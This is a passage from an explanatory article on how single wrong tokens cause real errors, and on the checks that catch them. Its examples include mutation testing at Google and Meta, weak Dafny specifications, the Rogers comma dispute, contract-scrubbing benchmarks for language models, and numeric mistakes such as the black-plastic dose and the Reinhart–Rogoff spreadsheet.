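if quantity >= 100:
    discount = 10
total = quantity * price * (100 - discount) / 100
```

The code has two tests, both with a unit price of 2. An order of 50 units should cost 100, and an order of 150 should cost 270. The tester first chooses the edit rules, which in this example are replacing a comparison, replacing an arithmetic operator and deleting a statement. A tool then applies them one at a time and runs both tests on each resulting mutant.

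| Edit | 50 units | 150 units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `< 0` becomes `<= 0` | 100 | 270 | Passes |
| `< 0` becomes `> 0` | 0 | 0 | Detected |
| Delete `quantity = 0` | 100 | 270 | Passes |
| `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | 100 | 270 | Passes |
| `>= 100` becomes `< 100` | 90 | 300 | Detected |
| Delete `discount = 10` | 100 | 300 | Detected |
| `100 - discount` becomes `100 + discount` | 100 | 330 | Detected |
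| `quantity * price` becomes `quantity + price` | 52 | 136.80 | Detected |

The first mutant is equivalent to the original, because all it adds is to replace a quantity of zero with zero, so the tester sets it aside. The mutation score is the share of the other mutants that the tests detect:

$$\frac{5}{8-1} \approx 71\%$$

The two remaining surviving mutants each reveal a missing test, one with a negative order and one with exactly 100 units. Adding both tests raises the score to 100%. If the tester had not recognized the equivalent mutant, the score could not have exceeded 7 out of 8. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent, and someone has to identify them, perhaps with a language model's help.

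The method can also expose an error that is already in the program. If the shop's program still had the wrong `>`, the edit to `>=` would produce the correct version, and the two original tests would pass on that too. The tool would then show the programmer that no test distinguishes `>` from `>=` here, which draws attention to the faulty token. But a perfect score would not show that 10% is the right discount, because that figure in the tests comes from whoever wrote them.

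### Mutants and real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real bugs from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared sets of tests with and without one test that exposed the bug. If the set with that test also detected more mutants, they called the bug coupled to those mutants.

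They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger edit rules, and no obvious rule would have worked for the remaining 17%. Some of this coupling arises because a test that reaches new code will usually detect some mutants there, whatever the bug is. Of the 258 added tests that reached no new code, 59% detected extra mutants, usually only a few. The coupling not explained by reaching new code involved swapped comparisons, swapped logical operators and deleted statements more often than other edits.

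Some of the bugs without a matching mutant were single wrong names. In one, the programmer called `indexOf`, which finds the first dot in a text, instead of `lastIndexOf`, which finds the last. Common edit rules change operators and numbers but rarely names, because a program contains so many names that could replace each other. So a good mutation score is better evidence against a wrong operator, such as `>`, than against a wrong name.

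*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real faults. About half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Programmers can therefore learn little about real bugs from most individual mutants, so a company that shows them mutants has to choose carefully.

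### Mutants at Google and Meta

Google shows surviving mutants to programmers during code review. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), Google's tool mutates only changed lines that existing tests already run, makes one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. It also skips code that is rarely worth testing, such as logging statements. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that programmers at first considered 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. The paper evaluates the improved tool on almost 17 million mutants, about 2 million of which the tool showed during reviews.

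To estimate how many bugs this could prevent, Petrović and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 1,043 of them (69%), at least one mutant passed the tests that existed before the repair but failed the tests added with it. A programmer who had seen that mutant earlier might have written the missing test and found the bug. The study used every possible mutant, whereas the everyday tool makes only one per line. But most mutants on the same line got the same result from the tests, so the everyday tool may not miss many of these bugs.

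A mutant can prevent a bug only if someone acts on it. *Please fix this mutant* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,806 mutants that the tool had shown during reviews. Programmers resolved 38% of them, and 60% of those that a reviewer had marked "Please fix". The sample deliberately overrepresented mutants that had drawn reactions, so 38% is not the rate for Google as a whole.

Meta has a language model write the mutants. An engineer describes a concern, such as a past privacy bug, and the model writes similar faults that the existing tests miss, then writes tests that catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports 571 new tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already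 ran, so coverage alone would not have shown their value, just as it would not for a test of the discount with exactly 100 units.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for bugs in a code change before it goes live. A model infers what the change is supposed to do and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the system makes a mutant of the old program and writes a test that passes on the old program but fails on the mutant. It then runs these tests on the real change. A failure shows that the change alters behavior that the test checks, but the programmer may have intended this, so automatic assessors filter the results before anyone contacts an engineer.

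The study covers 22,126 generated tests, but the team contacted engineers only 41 times. Eight of these reports identified real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. That precision, about 20%, is low, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The study did not measure recall, so we don't know how many bugs in the same changes went unnoticed.

### Compilers and type checks

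Some checks don't need test inputs. Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error when the engine evaluates it. If someone types `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner` in a rule that forbids something, the ban may silently stop working. Cedar's validator checks every rule against a list of existing names and rejects the misspelled rule before anyone uses it.

In many languages, the compiler rejects a misspelled variable, and a type checker rejects a date where the program needs a number. Compiler warnings also cover code that is legal but suspicious, such as the `=` inside a condition in the Linux backdoor attempt. These checks run the same way on every line, so they nearly eliminate the kinds of error they cover.

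The discount error passes them all, since `>` and `>=` both compare two numbers and both are common. Just and colleagues also found six bugs that involved swapped arguments of the same type, which a type checker accepts. Programmers can make such swaps detectable by defining narrower types. If prices and quantities have different types, for example, a program that swaps them will not compile.

### Proofs and their specifications

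A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input at once, including the one in a million. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a tool checks a proof that the code satisfies it. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the specification for the discount could be:

```
ensures quantity >= 100 <==> discount == 10
```

The symbol `<==>` means "exactly when", so the verifier would reject the program with the wrong `>` without running any tests. But the specification has decisive tokens too, and if one is wrong, the proof can be correct while customers get the wrong bill. If someone writes `>` instead of `>=` in this line, the verifier accepts the wrong program and rejects the right one. If someone writes `==>` ("if, then") instead of `<==>`, the line doesn't restrict orders below 100, so a program that gives every customer 10% off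 passes.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a program that should list the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification used `==>` where it needed `<==>`, so it required every listed element to be in both arrays but did not require the program to list every shared element. A version that always returned an empty list therefore passed verification.

Their tool finds such gaps by mutation testing, with the verifier in place of the tests. If a mutant still passes verification, either it is equivalent to the original program or the specification is too weak. They ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications. They also cite an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified systems, some due to wrong or incomplete specifications.

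### Specifications written by AI

Language models can now write specifications as well as programs, and a model that misunderstands a requirement could make the same mistake in both. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes soundness, which means that a specification accepts correct behavior, from completeness, which means that it rejects incorrect behavior. Reading a specification is not a reliable way to check completeness. The paper mentions a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labeled "strong" but an automated check found incomplete.

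Several recent methods test a specification before anyone relies on a proof. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) starts from inputs with known correct outputs and searches for a wrong output that the specification accepts. It tries random outputs first, then small changes to the correct one. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, including some that are off by one. The specification's score is the share of these outputs that the specification rejects.

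For an order of 100 units at a price of 2, such a test would check that the specification accepts a total of 180 and rejects 200. A specification that wrongly uses `>` would fail. But it could get a perfect score if the test cases included only orders of 50 and 150 units, so whoever tests a specification still has to find the boundary. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, that rejecting a mutant shows only that a specification excludes at least one wrong output. It also notes that the original description may be ambiguous, in which case the reference answers represent only one reading of it.

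Another approach is to have one model write the specification and another write the program, and to treat a successful proof as a sign that both interpreted the rules the same way. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) points out that the second model can write a program that simply calls the first model's specification, so the proof succeeds without any independent interpretation. The researchers search the programs for such calls and exclude those cases from their count of agreements. They also use mutants to check whether each specification is strict enough.

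### What a proof leaves out

A short theorem can rule out many errors. The Lean project (2026) reports that an AI converted the compression library zlib to the Lean language and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original, as long as the data fits within a size limit. The proof rules out any wrong token that would corrupt such data. But a compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so the proof does not show that the library compresses anything. The converted library also passed a test suite, which can check for things the theorem leaves out.

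kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib in April 2026. In 105 million executions, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One could make the program stop working and was in a part that had no specification. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need and that the proofs assume is correct.

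The proof checker can have bugs too. Lean keeps its trusted kernel small, and other people have written independent checkers, but in July 2026 both the kernel and one of these checkers accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture (Openwall, 2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another Lean bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof look valid. People wrote both false proofs to exploit a bug, so an accidental wrong token is unlikely to get through this way. A verified program is much more likely to give the wrong answer because of a mistake in its specification.

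## Contract clauses

A programmer who suspects that a `>` should be `>=` can test the boundary value, but a lawyer can't run a contract to see whether it works. Two companies that disagree about a comma have to take the question to a judge, an arbitrator or a regulator, and most clauses are never tested this way. A wrong token can sit in a signed contract for years before anyone has a reason to notice it, and by then the two sides usually want it to mean different things.

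Testing AI reviewers is harder for the same reason. Hoffman recalls in *Contract MadLibs* that when courts were urged to use language models to help interpret contracts, critics objected that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The objection does not apply to some contract errors, since a reference to clause 14 is wrong on any theory of meaning if the contract has only 12 clauses. But for a comma, the closest thing to an answer key is a ruling, and a well-known Canadian ruling on a comma stood for less than 13 months.

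### The Rogers comma

In May 2002 the cable company Rogers signed an agreement with Aliant, a telephone company, to attach its cables to poles in New Brunswick for 9.60 Canadian dollars per pole per year. Some of the poles belonged to Aliant and others to NB Power, an electricity company that let Aliant handle such requests. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal telecommunications regulator had no authority over power companies' poles. NB Power then took back control of its poles and in October 2004 began billing Rogers $18.91 per pole, with later increases to $23.50 and $28.05. On 31 January 2005 Aliant gave Rogers notice that their agreement would end a year later.

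Aliant's right to do this depended on clause 8.1, under which the agreement was to run "for a period of five (5) years from the date it is made ...". There is a comma both before and after the words about renewal.

Aliant argued that the comma before "unless" closed the phrase about renewals, so the words about notice applied to everything before them, including the first five years. This would let either side leave at any time by giving a year's notice. Rogers argued that notice could only end the agreement when a five-year term ran out, because otherwise the promise of five years would mean nothing. Aliant would then be bound until 31 May 2007.

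The regulator, the CRTC (2006), sided with Aliant on 28 July 2006 and called the wording "clear and unambiguous". It reasoned that the comma, by "the rules of punctuation", made the notice phrase apply to both terms. It also reasoned that the clause would have included a deadline for notice if notice counted only at the end of a term, but there was none. This second reason does not depend on punctuation, and Aliant later argued that the ruling would stand without any analysis of commas. The CRTC might have reached the same result without the comma, so it is not certain that the comma was a decisive token.

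Rogers asked for a review, arguing among other things that the supposed punctuation rule did not exist. The CRTC (2007) reversed its decision on 20 August 2007 without settling that argument. The contract followed a standard form that the CRTC had approved in English and French in 2000. Under the French text, the contract renews unless one side gives notice "un an avant l'expiration du contrat" (a year before the contract expires), which can be read in only one way. Aliant objected that the parties had not signed the French version. The CRTC replied that both versions carried equal authority because it had imposed the form itself. It now found two possible readings of the English, although it had found only one a year earlier, and it preferred the French version because that matched one of the two.

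Rogers had not submitted the French text the first time. Comparing the two approved versions would have shown that only one set a deadline for notice. In *Rogers Victory in the Comma Case*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting and Rogers's expert witness on punctuation, recounts that he had recommended the French arrangement before learning of it. Stating the deadline was the better repair, because a clause that takes a punctuation expert to interpret will probably cause trouble with or without its comma.

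Rogers gained no money from the reversal and, according to Mondaq (2007), lost what it had won in the first decision. The regulator concluded that it could not enforce any promise about NB Power's poles, and it withdrew the part of its first decision that had held Aliant to the $9.60 rate for those poles until February 2006.

People called this the "million dollar comma", but Mondaq puts the sum at about $700,000, and Adams repeats that figure and calls it modest. Neither ruling gives a total. NB Power's bills covered an estimated 90,754 poles, before a 20% surcharge. If the comma decided who paid the increase on all of them from February 2006 to May 2007, the extra cost would be about $1.0 million at the $18 per pole that Mondaq reports, or about $2.1 million at NB Power's announced rates. The $700,000 figure may reflect fewer poles or a lower final price.

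### A letter and a missing comma in court

Two court cases about other legal documents involved equally small differences. On 28 January 2009 the High Court in England ordered the winding up (compulsory closure) of Taylor & Son Limited, a Manchester company. The order sent to Companies House, which keeps the British register of companies, gave the company's name but not its registration number. An examiner therefore searched by name, found at least two close matches and recorded the order against Taylor & Sons Limited, an unrelated steel fabricator in South Wales.

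Edis (2015), the judge in *Sebry v Companies House*, called this a careless mistake in a simple operation. The examiner had about 33 years' experience and processed some 200 documents that day, roughly one every two minutes. Edis did not think the workload fully explained the error, because such days were common and mistakes very rare. None of the witnesses knew of an earlier one. The low-prevalence effect would lead one to expect a miss in this situation, though a single case can't confirm the effect. Three weeks earlier, officials at a separate office in Manchester had also overlooked the "s", confused the two companies and telephoned the wrong managing director.

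Following its own policy would have prevented Companies House's mistake. Since 2003 it was supposed to reject winding-up orders that lacked a company number, but the examiner thought the policy was a training document. He estimated that 40% to 60% of orders arrived without a number, and staff usually looked it up themselves. The number works like a digest in software, because two companies' names can differ by one letter while their numbers are completely different.

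The Welsh company's accountant noticed the false entry on the next working day, and Companies House removed it after the company's solicitor called. According to the directors, suppliers then demanded immediate payment, the company ran out of cash and the bank would not lend more. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 9 April. Edis found that the error had caused the company to go into administration and that Companies House had owed it a duty of care. BBC News' *Appeal in £8.8m Companies House spelling mistake case* (2016) reports that another judge later gave permission to appeal.

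The second case, *O'Connor v Oakhurst Dairy*, was about Maine's overtime law. The law exempted several kinds of work with perishable food, in a list that ended "storing, packing for shipment or distribution". The dairy's drivers distributed milk but did not pack it. A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution a separate exempt activity, and the drivers would have had no claim. Without the comma, the last item could be read as packing alone, whether for shipment or for distribution. Arnold & Porter's *Statutory Interpretation* sets out the wording and the dairy's position.

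The grammar partly supported each side. Every other activity in the list ended in "-ing", which suggested that "distribution" belonged with "shipment", as the drivers argued. But if packing was the last item, a reader would expect an "or" before it, which supported the dairy. The rule in Maine's drafting manual was also to leave out the comma before the last item in a list, so the missing comma was weak evidence of what the law's writers meant.

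A federal appeals court found the law ambiguous in March 2017 and ruled for the drivers, according to ABA Journal's *Oxford comma issue benefits drivers in overtime case*. Workforce Bulletin's *Maine Delivery Drivers Deemed Overtime Eligible for Want of a Comma* estimates that the case could cost the dairy up to $10 million.

A French text decided the Canadian case, and the Maine court resolved the doubt in the workers' favor. A reviewer who had only the disputed sentence in either case could have reported that it had two meanings, but could not have known which one would be adopted. For a contract still in draft, that report is enough, because the parties can rewrite the sentence.

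### Scrubbing

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer normally checks the final draft for slips, making sure that it is consistent and records the deal correctly, without renegotiating the terms. Lawyers call this scrubbing. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as routine, painstaking work on long documents.

Most of the checks rely on repetition. Take an invented loan agreement for $500,000, which the borrower will repay in ten instalments of $50,000.

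| Check | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | "Final Repayment Day" where the contract defines "Final Repayment Date" | "Lender" in place of "Borrower", since the contract defines both |
| Cross-references | A reference to clause 4.5 after an edit has deleted that clause | A reference to 4.3 instead of 4.4, if both exist |
| Dates | A first instalment due before the lender pays out the loan | A wrong date that the contract repeats consistently |
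| Amounts | Ten instalments of $5,000, which do not add up to $500,000 | A wrong interest rate that appears only once |
| Negations | "May repay early" in one clause and "may not repay early" in another | A missing "not" in the only clause on the subject |
| Comparison with the last agreed draft | Any change since that draft | Any error already in it |

The first four checks work when the contract contains the same information twice, because a typo in one place then conflicts with the other. Software can do some of this checking, such as listing capitalized terms with no definition and references to clauses that don't exist. A person or a language model still has to decide whether a reference to an existing clause points to the right one.

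Errors in negation are harder to catch. Removing "not" from "the Borrower may not repay early" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. If no other clause mentions early repayment, the lawyer can catch the error only by knowing what the parties agreed, perhaps from a summary of terms or from emails.

A diff against the last agreed draft would show the lost "not" immediately, if that draft contained it. This comparison is the most reliable of the six, as it is for software, but it is also the least helpful for finding an old mistake. The comma in the Rogers agreement was part of the standard English form, so comparing the agreement with that form would not have revealed the problem.

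Missing clauses are also easy to overlook, since absent text rarely conflicts with anything. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute over a casino project whose contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the contract fee. A lawyer could have noticed the gap by comparing the contract with a template that contained the usual waiver.

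### AI models as scrubbers

For the ContractScrub benchmark, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, experienced lawyers prepared contracts with errors such as misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. Bang and colleagues measure performance by recall, which suits a final check because a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, whereas a missed error stays in the contract the parties sign. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, also use the benchmark as one of six tests of how well the company's own language model understands contracts.

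The main figure is macro average recall, the average of the recall for each category of error. A rare kind of error therefore counts as much as a common one. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 misused terms but only 3 of 10 wrong references. Its overall recall is 93 out of 110, or 85%, but its macro average recall is the average of 90% and 30%, or 60%.

In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *ContractScrub* reports that only one model scored above 0.60. The version that Bang and colleagues posted on 20 August 2026 instead has one model reaching 0.75. Chen and colleagues published another set of scores the same month, which can be compared with the same models' results on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam:

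| Model | ContractScrub | Bar exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 95.9 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 86.8 |

None of these models reaches 0.75, so the August versions probably cover different models or settings. In each version, the best model still misses a sizable share of the errors. Bar exam results did not predict scrubbing performance well. The first five models are within 6 points of each other on the exam questions but 14 points apart on scrubbing, where the model with the best exam score came third.

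If the ContractScrub column reports recall, as the benchmark's paper does, GPT-5.4 misses about a third of the errors. Recall counts all errors equally, so missing a harmless misuse of a term lowers the score as much as missing a wrong amount that could be ruinous.

Four of the six people who built ContractScrub also worked on Thomson, so the newer scores are not an independent check. Still, they don't seem to show favoritism, since Thomson came fourth. Thomson is a version of Qwen3.5 with further training, which raised its score from 40.9 to 56.3, so training can reduce the weakness. Models released since August may well do better.

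### CLAUSE and the reviewer that nearly always answers "yes"

CLAUSE, a benchmark by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, relies far less on lawyers than ContractScrub does. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash alter real US commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements from two existing collections, CUAD and ContractNLI, producing 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 edits. The edits fall into ten categories, because each of five kinds (ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, structural flaws and contradictions) can conflict with either another part of the contract or the law.

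A Gemini model then used related clauses or legal texts to judge whether each edit created a real contradiction, and the researchers discarded the edits that did not. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic. Three experts in language processing, not law, reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of it, with almost perfect agreement. The paper describes this sample as 25% of the dataset but also as 13,275 edits, which would be 55% of the published total. The sample may have come from a larger set that existed before the discards.

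In the first test, a model was given original and altered documents and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92% on most CUAD categories, but its precision was about 49% and its accuracy about 48%.

Those figures are close to what a program would get by answering "yes" every time. Given 100 altered contracts and 100 originals, it would catch all 100 alterations and raise 100 false alarms, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Gemini's scores imply that about half of the CUAD documents were altered, and that Gemini answered "yes" slightly more often for the originals (about 95%) than for the altered ones (about 92%). GPT-4 did much the same with equivalent mutants, calling nearly every edit harmful.

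Roy Choudhury and colleagues do mention Gemini's "high-recall (90%+), low-precision strategy", but they rank it first because they use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 64% on most CUAD categories. Always answering "yes" would score about 66%, more than any of the four models achieved in any CUAD category. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better than guessing in some categories, with accuracy of up to 54.7%.

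Three of the four models mostly got lower F1 scores on ContractNLI, and the researchers conclude that its contracts are harder. However, GPT-4o-mini scored higher there in seven of the ten categories. The base rate explains at least part of the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scores imply that only about a third of the ContractNLI documents were altered, so a reviewer that nearly always answers "yes" will be right about a third of the time.

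GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CUAD was between 32% and 36%, although a model that can't detect the alterations should score near 50%. Some other difference between the original and altered contracts may have influenced its answers, in which case the other models' scores are also hard to interpret. The originals are real contracts and may contain real mistakes, so some of the false alarms could be correct.

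In a later test, the models had to quote each faulty passage and explain what was wrong. A quotation counted as a hit if it shared a sentence with the altered text. This is lenient for single-token errors, because a model could quote the right sentence and still overlook the wrong word. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced misses but produced more false alarms. AI judges rated the explanations as clear but incomplete. When an edit broke a law, the models rarely named the right law, and even the best average was below 14%.

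The four models were small or inexpensive and available by 2025 (the fourth was Llama 3.3), so CLAUSE is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. It is also only loosely about decisive tokens, because many of its edits remove information or rewrite whole phrases, and the scores do not separate these from changes to a single word, number or comma.

Both benchmarks use deliberately planted errors. *ContraVis* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing contradictions in contracts, reports that no public benchmark has naturally occurring contradictions across whole contracts. The difference between planted and natural errors may matter, since *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) found that training a model on planted contract problems did not carry over to checklists based on expert commentary. *ContraVis* also warns that models may do worse when the conflicting passages are far apart in a long agreement,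 and AI code reviewers have similar trouble with distant passages. The tool therefore shows a lawyer both passages in context, and the experts who tried it used that comparison to decide which of the model's suggestions to accept.

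## Numbers, formulas and spreadsheets

A calculation has one correct result for given inputs, so anyone with the inputs can check it by redoing it. Numerical errors go uncaught because people rarely do this. A misspelled word looks wrong, but a reader who doesn't know roughly what number to expect can't tell that 42,000 should be 420,000.

### How one wrong number spreads

How much a wrong number changes the result depends on the operations that follow. If one factor in a multiplication is ten times too small, so is the product. But if one of $n$ numbers is off by $\delta$, their mean is off by only $\delta/n$.

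Subtraction can turn a small percentage error into a large one. Suppose a company has revenue of 1,000 and costs of 950, and someone types the costs as 905. The costs are about 5% too low, but the profit comes out at 95 instead of 50, which is 90% too high. The last step of a calculation is often a comparison, such as whether a dose exceeds a limit, and an error may reverse the answer or have no effect.

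### A missing zero in a reference dose

In 2024 a paper in *Chemosphere* reported flame retardants in black plastic household goods, including kitchen utensils. The researchers estimated that someone using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209. The US reference dose, a daily amount that should carry no appreciable health risk, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, the researchers multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000.

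The estimated intake therefore appeared to be 83% of the reference dose instead of 8%. In McGill University's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, Joe Schwarcz redid the multiplication and pointed out the error. New Zealand's food safety agency also noticed it and contacted the journal, according to RNZ (2024). The blog post *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen* (2024) calls it understandable that the reviewers missed the error among so many zeros, but is less forgiving of the researchers.

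Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, corrected the figure and wrote that their overall conclusion still held. That is fair for the contamination, since the laboratory measurements did not depend on the multiplication. But the comparison with the reference dose, which had made the utensils sound dangerous, was wrong.

The estimated intake of 34,700 nanograms was also wrong. In a second correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study, and they lowered the estimate to 7,900 nanograms, about 2% of the reference dose. Schwarcz's check and the first correction had both relied on the 34,700 figure.

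### An extra zero in an earnings release

On 13 February 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft announced that it expected its profit margin to grow by about 500 basis points (five percentage points) that year. The correct figure was 50 basis points (half a percentage point).

Mufarech (2024), in *Lyft’s monumental ‘clerical error’ in a press release sent its shares soaring*, reports that Lyft's shares rose 67% in after-hours trading. Less than an hour after the release, an analyst on a conference call asked about an incorrect figure in the release, and Lyft's chief financial officer corrected it. By 8 p.m. in New York, the shares had lost nearly all of the gain.

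The mistaken forecast of a 500-basis-point improvement could have looked plausible because Lyft's margin had just improved by about that much. The corrected release gives a margin of −3.5% for 2022 and 1.6% for 2023, an improvement of 510 basis points (Lyft, 2024).

The release also contained the numbers needed to catch the mistake. Lyft expected a first-quarter profit of $50 million to $55 million, by the measure it uses for this margin. An extra 500 basis points would raise the full-year margin to 6.6%. If bookings grew by about 15% from $13.8 billion, the year's profit would be about $1 billion. Lyft would then have to earn around $330 million in each of the other three quarters, about six times its first-quarter forecast. With an extra 50 basis points, it would need about $93 million in each of those quarters, close to the $92 million it made in the third quarter of 2023.

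### A range that ended five rows early

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries grew much more slowly when public debt exceeded 90% of annual economic output. They put average growth from 1946 to 2009 at −0.1% a year above that level and 2.8% in the category just below it. Politicians in several countries cited the paper to argue for cutting public debt.

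Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results from the data on the economists' website. They asked for the working spreadsheet and received it from the economists in April 2013. Its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44, but the countries filled rows 30 to 49, so one wrong digit had left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

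This digit is the best-known part of the case, but it had only a small effect. The published −0.1% was an average of seven countries' own averages, in the order Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US:

$$\frac{2.9+2.4+1.0+0.7-7.9+2.4-2.0}{7} \approx -0.07$$

Austria and Denmark never had such high debt in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately excluded the years when Australia and Canada did, so correcting the range adds only Belgium, with 2.6%. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the mistake and put its effect on this average at 0.3 percentage points. They also checked every cell and found a few blanks that should have been numbers.

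The summary also had the wrong figure for New Zealand, because somebody had copied −7.6 from the country's sheet as −7.9. Averaging reduced this error from 0.3 to 0.04 percentage points, which was just enough to change the rounded average from 0.0% to −0.1%.

Most of the remaining difference came from choices about data and method. The −7.6% was New Zealand's growth in 1951 alone, yet it counted as much as the UK's average over 19 years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out New Zealand's other four high-debt years, and its economy grew by more than 7% in three of them. Herndon and colleagues included all the missing years, gave each year equal weight and got 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff rejected the criticism of their weighting. Their final corrections give 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the source they use for New Zealand's growth.

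### A flipped sign in protein structures

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang and colleagues published five papers on the structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE. They retracted all five because of an error caused by a minus sign.

To find a protein's structure, researchers send X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the pattern of spots that results. The spots come in pairs, and the small difference within each pair contains information about the structure:

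$$\Delta = |F(h,k,l)| - |F(-h,-k,-l)|$$

Here $F$ describes the strength of a spot, and $h$, $k$ and $l$ are whole numbers that identify it. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that an in-house program swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The data then produced a mirror image of the real protein. Chang's group tried to fit an unmirrored protein into this image, so nearly every atom ended up in the wrong place.

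To find out why the usual statistics had not revealed the problem, Jeffrey flipped the signs in data for two other proteins and ran standard programs on them. The statistics hardly changed, because they depend on the size of the differences, not their sign. The calculation also needs the positions of a few heavy atoms, and the data fit two mirror-image arrangements of these atoms equally well. Researchers normally choose the arrangement that gives a readable map of the protein. With flipped data, this is the wrong arrangement, and the two reversals together produce a map that looks fine.

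A more detailed map would have shown the protein's spirals turning the wrong way. In one of Jeffrey's tests, their direction was visible at a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (a smaller number means finer detail) but very hard to see at 4.5, the resolution of Chang's first MsbA structure.

However, the model agreed poorly with measurements the researchers had set aside for testing, which was a warning sign. They attributed the mismatch to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. The agreement improved, but the structure was still wrong. Work by other groups exposed the errors in 2006.

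### Five checks

The first check is independent recomputation: a second person calculates the result from the same inputs without copying the first person's formulas. This takes seconds for 7,000 times 60. It misses the error if both people misinterpret a formula in the same way, as can also happen when two people write separate versions of a program.

A control total is a sum or count that the checker knows in advance. Reinhart and Rogoff were studying 20 countries, so a cell that counted the rows in the average would have exposed the error by showing 15. Comparing the sum of the country averages in the summary with the sum of the originals would have revealed the −7.9. Control totals don't detect swaps like the one in Chang's program, which exchanged the two values in each pair and so left their sum the same.

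A unit check carries the units through the calculation. Nanograms per kilogram times kilograms correctly gives nanograms, so this check would have missed the lost zero, and it would have missed the other three errors because their units were also right. A unit check is useful when someone mixes two systems of measurement. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one team's software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another team's treated the data as newton-seconds, so the values were too small by a factor of 4.45.

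An order-of-magnitude estimate needs only the leading digits and the number of zeros. For 7,000 times 60, seven times six is 42 and the two numbers have four zeros in total, so the answer is 420,000. The estimate of Lyft's quarterly profits is the same kind of check. It would not have revealed the wrong range, which changed an average by less than half a percentage point, or the wrong sign, which left the size of every number unchanged.

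The most thorough check is to rerun everything from the raw data, including any conversions and copying between files. This takes the most work, and it fails if it repeats the faulty step. For example, rerunning Chang's own program would have flipped the signs again. Jeffrey recommends widely used, well-tested programs for this reason, and also argues that researchers should publish the data others need to check a structure.

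| Error | Checks likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 instead of 420,000 | Recomputation, rough estimate, full rerun | Control total, unit check |
| 500 basis points instead of 50 | Rough estimate; recomputation or a full rerun inside Lyft | Control total, unit check |
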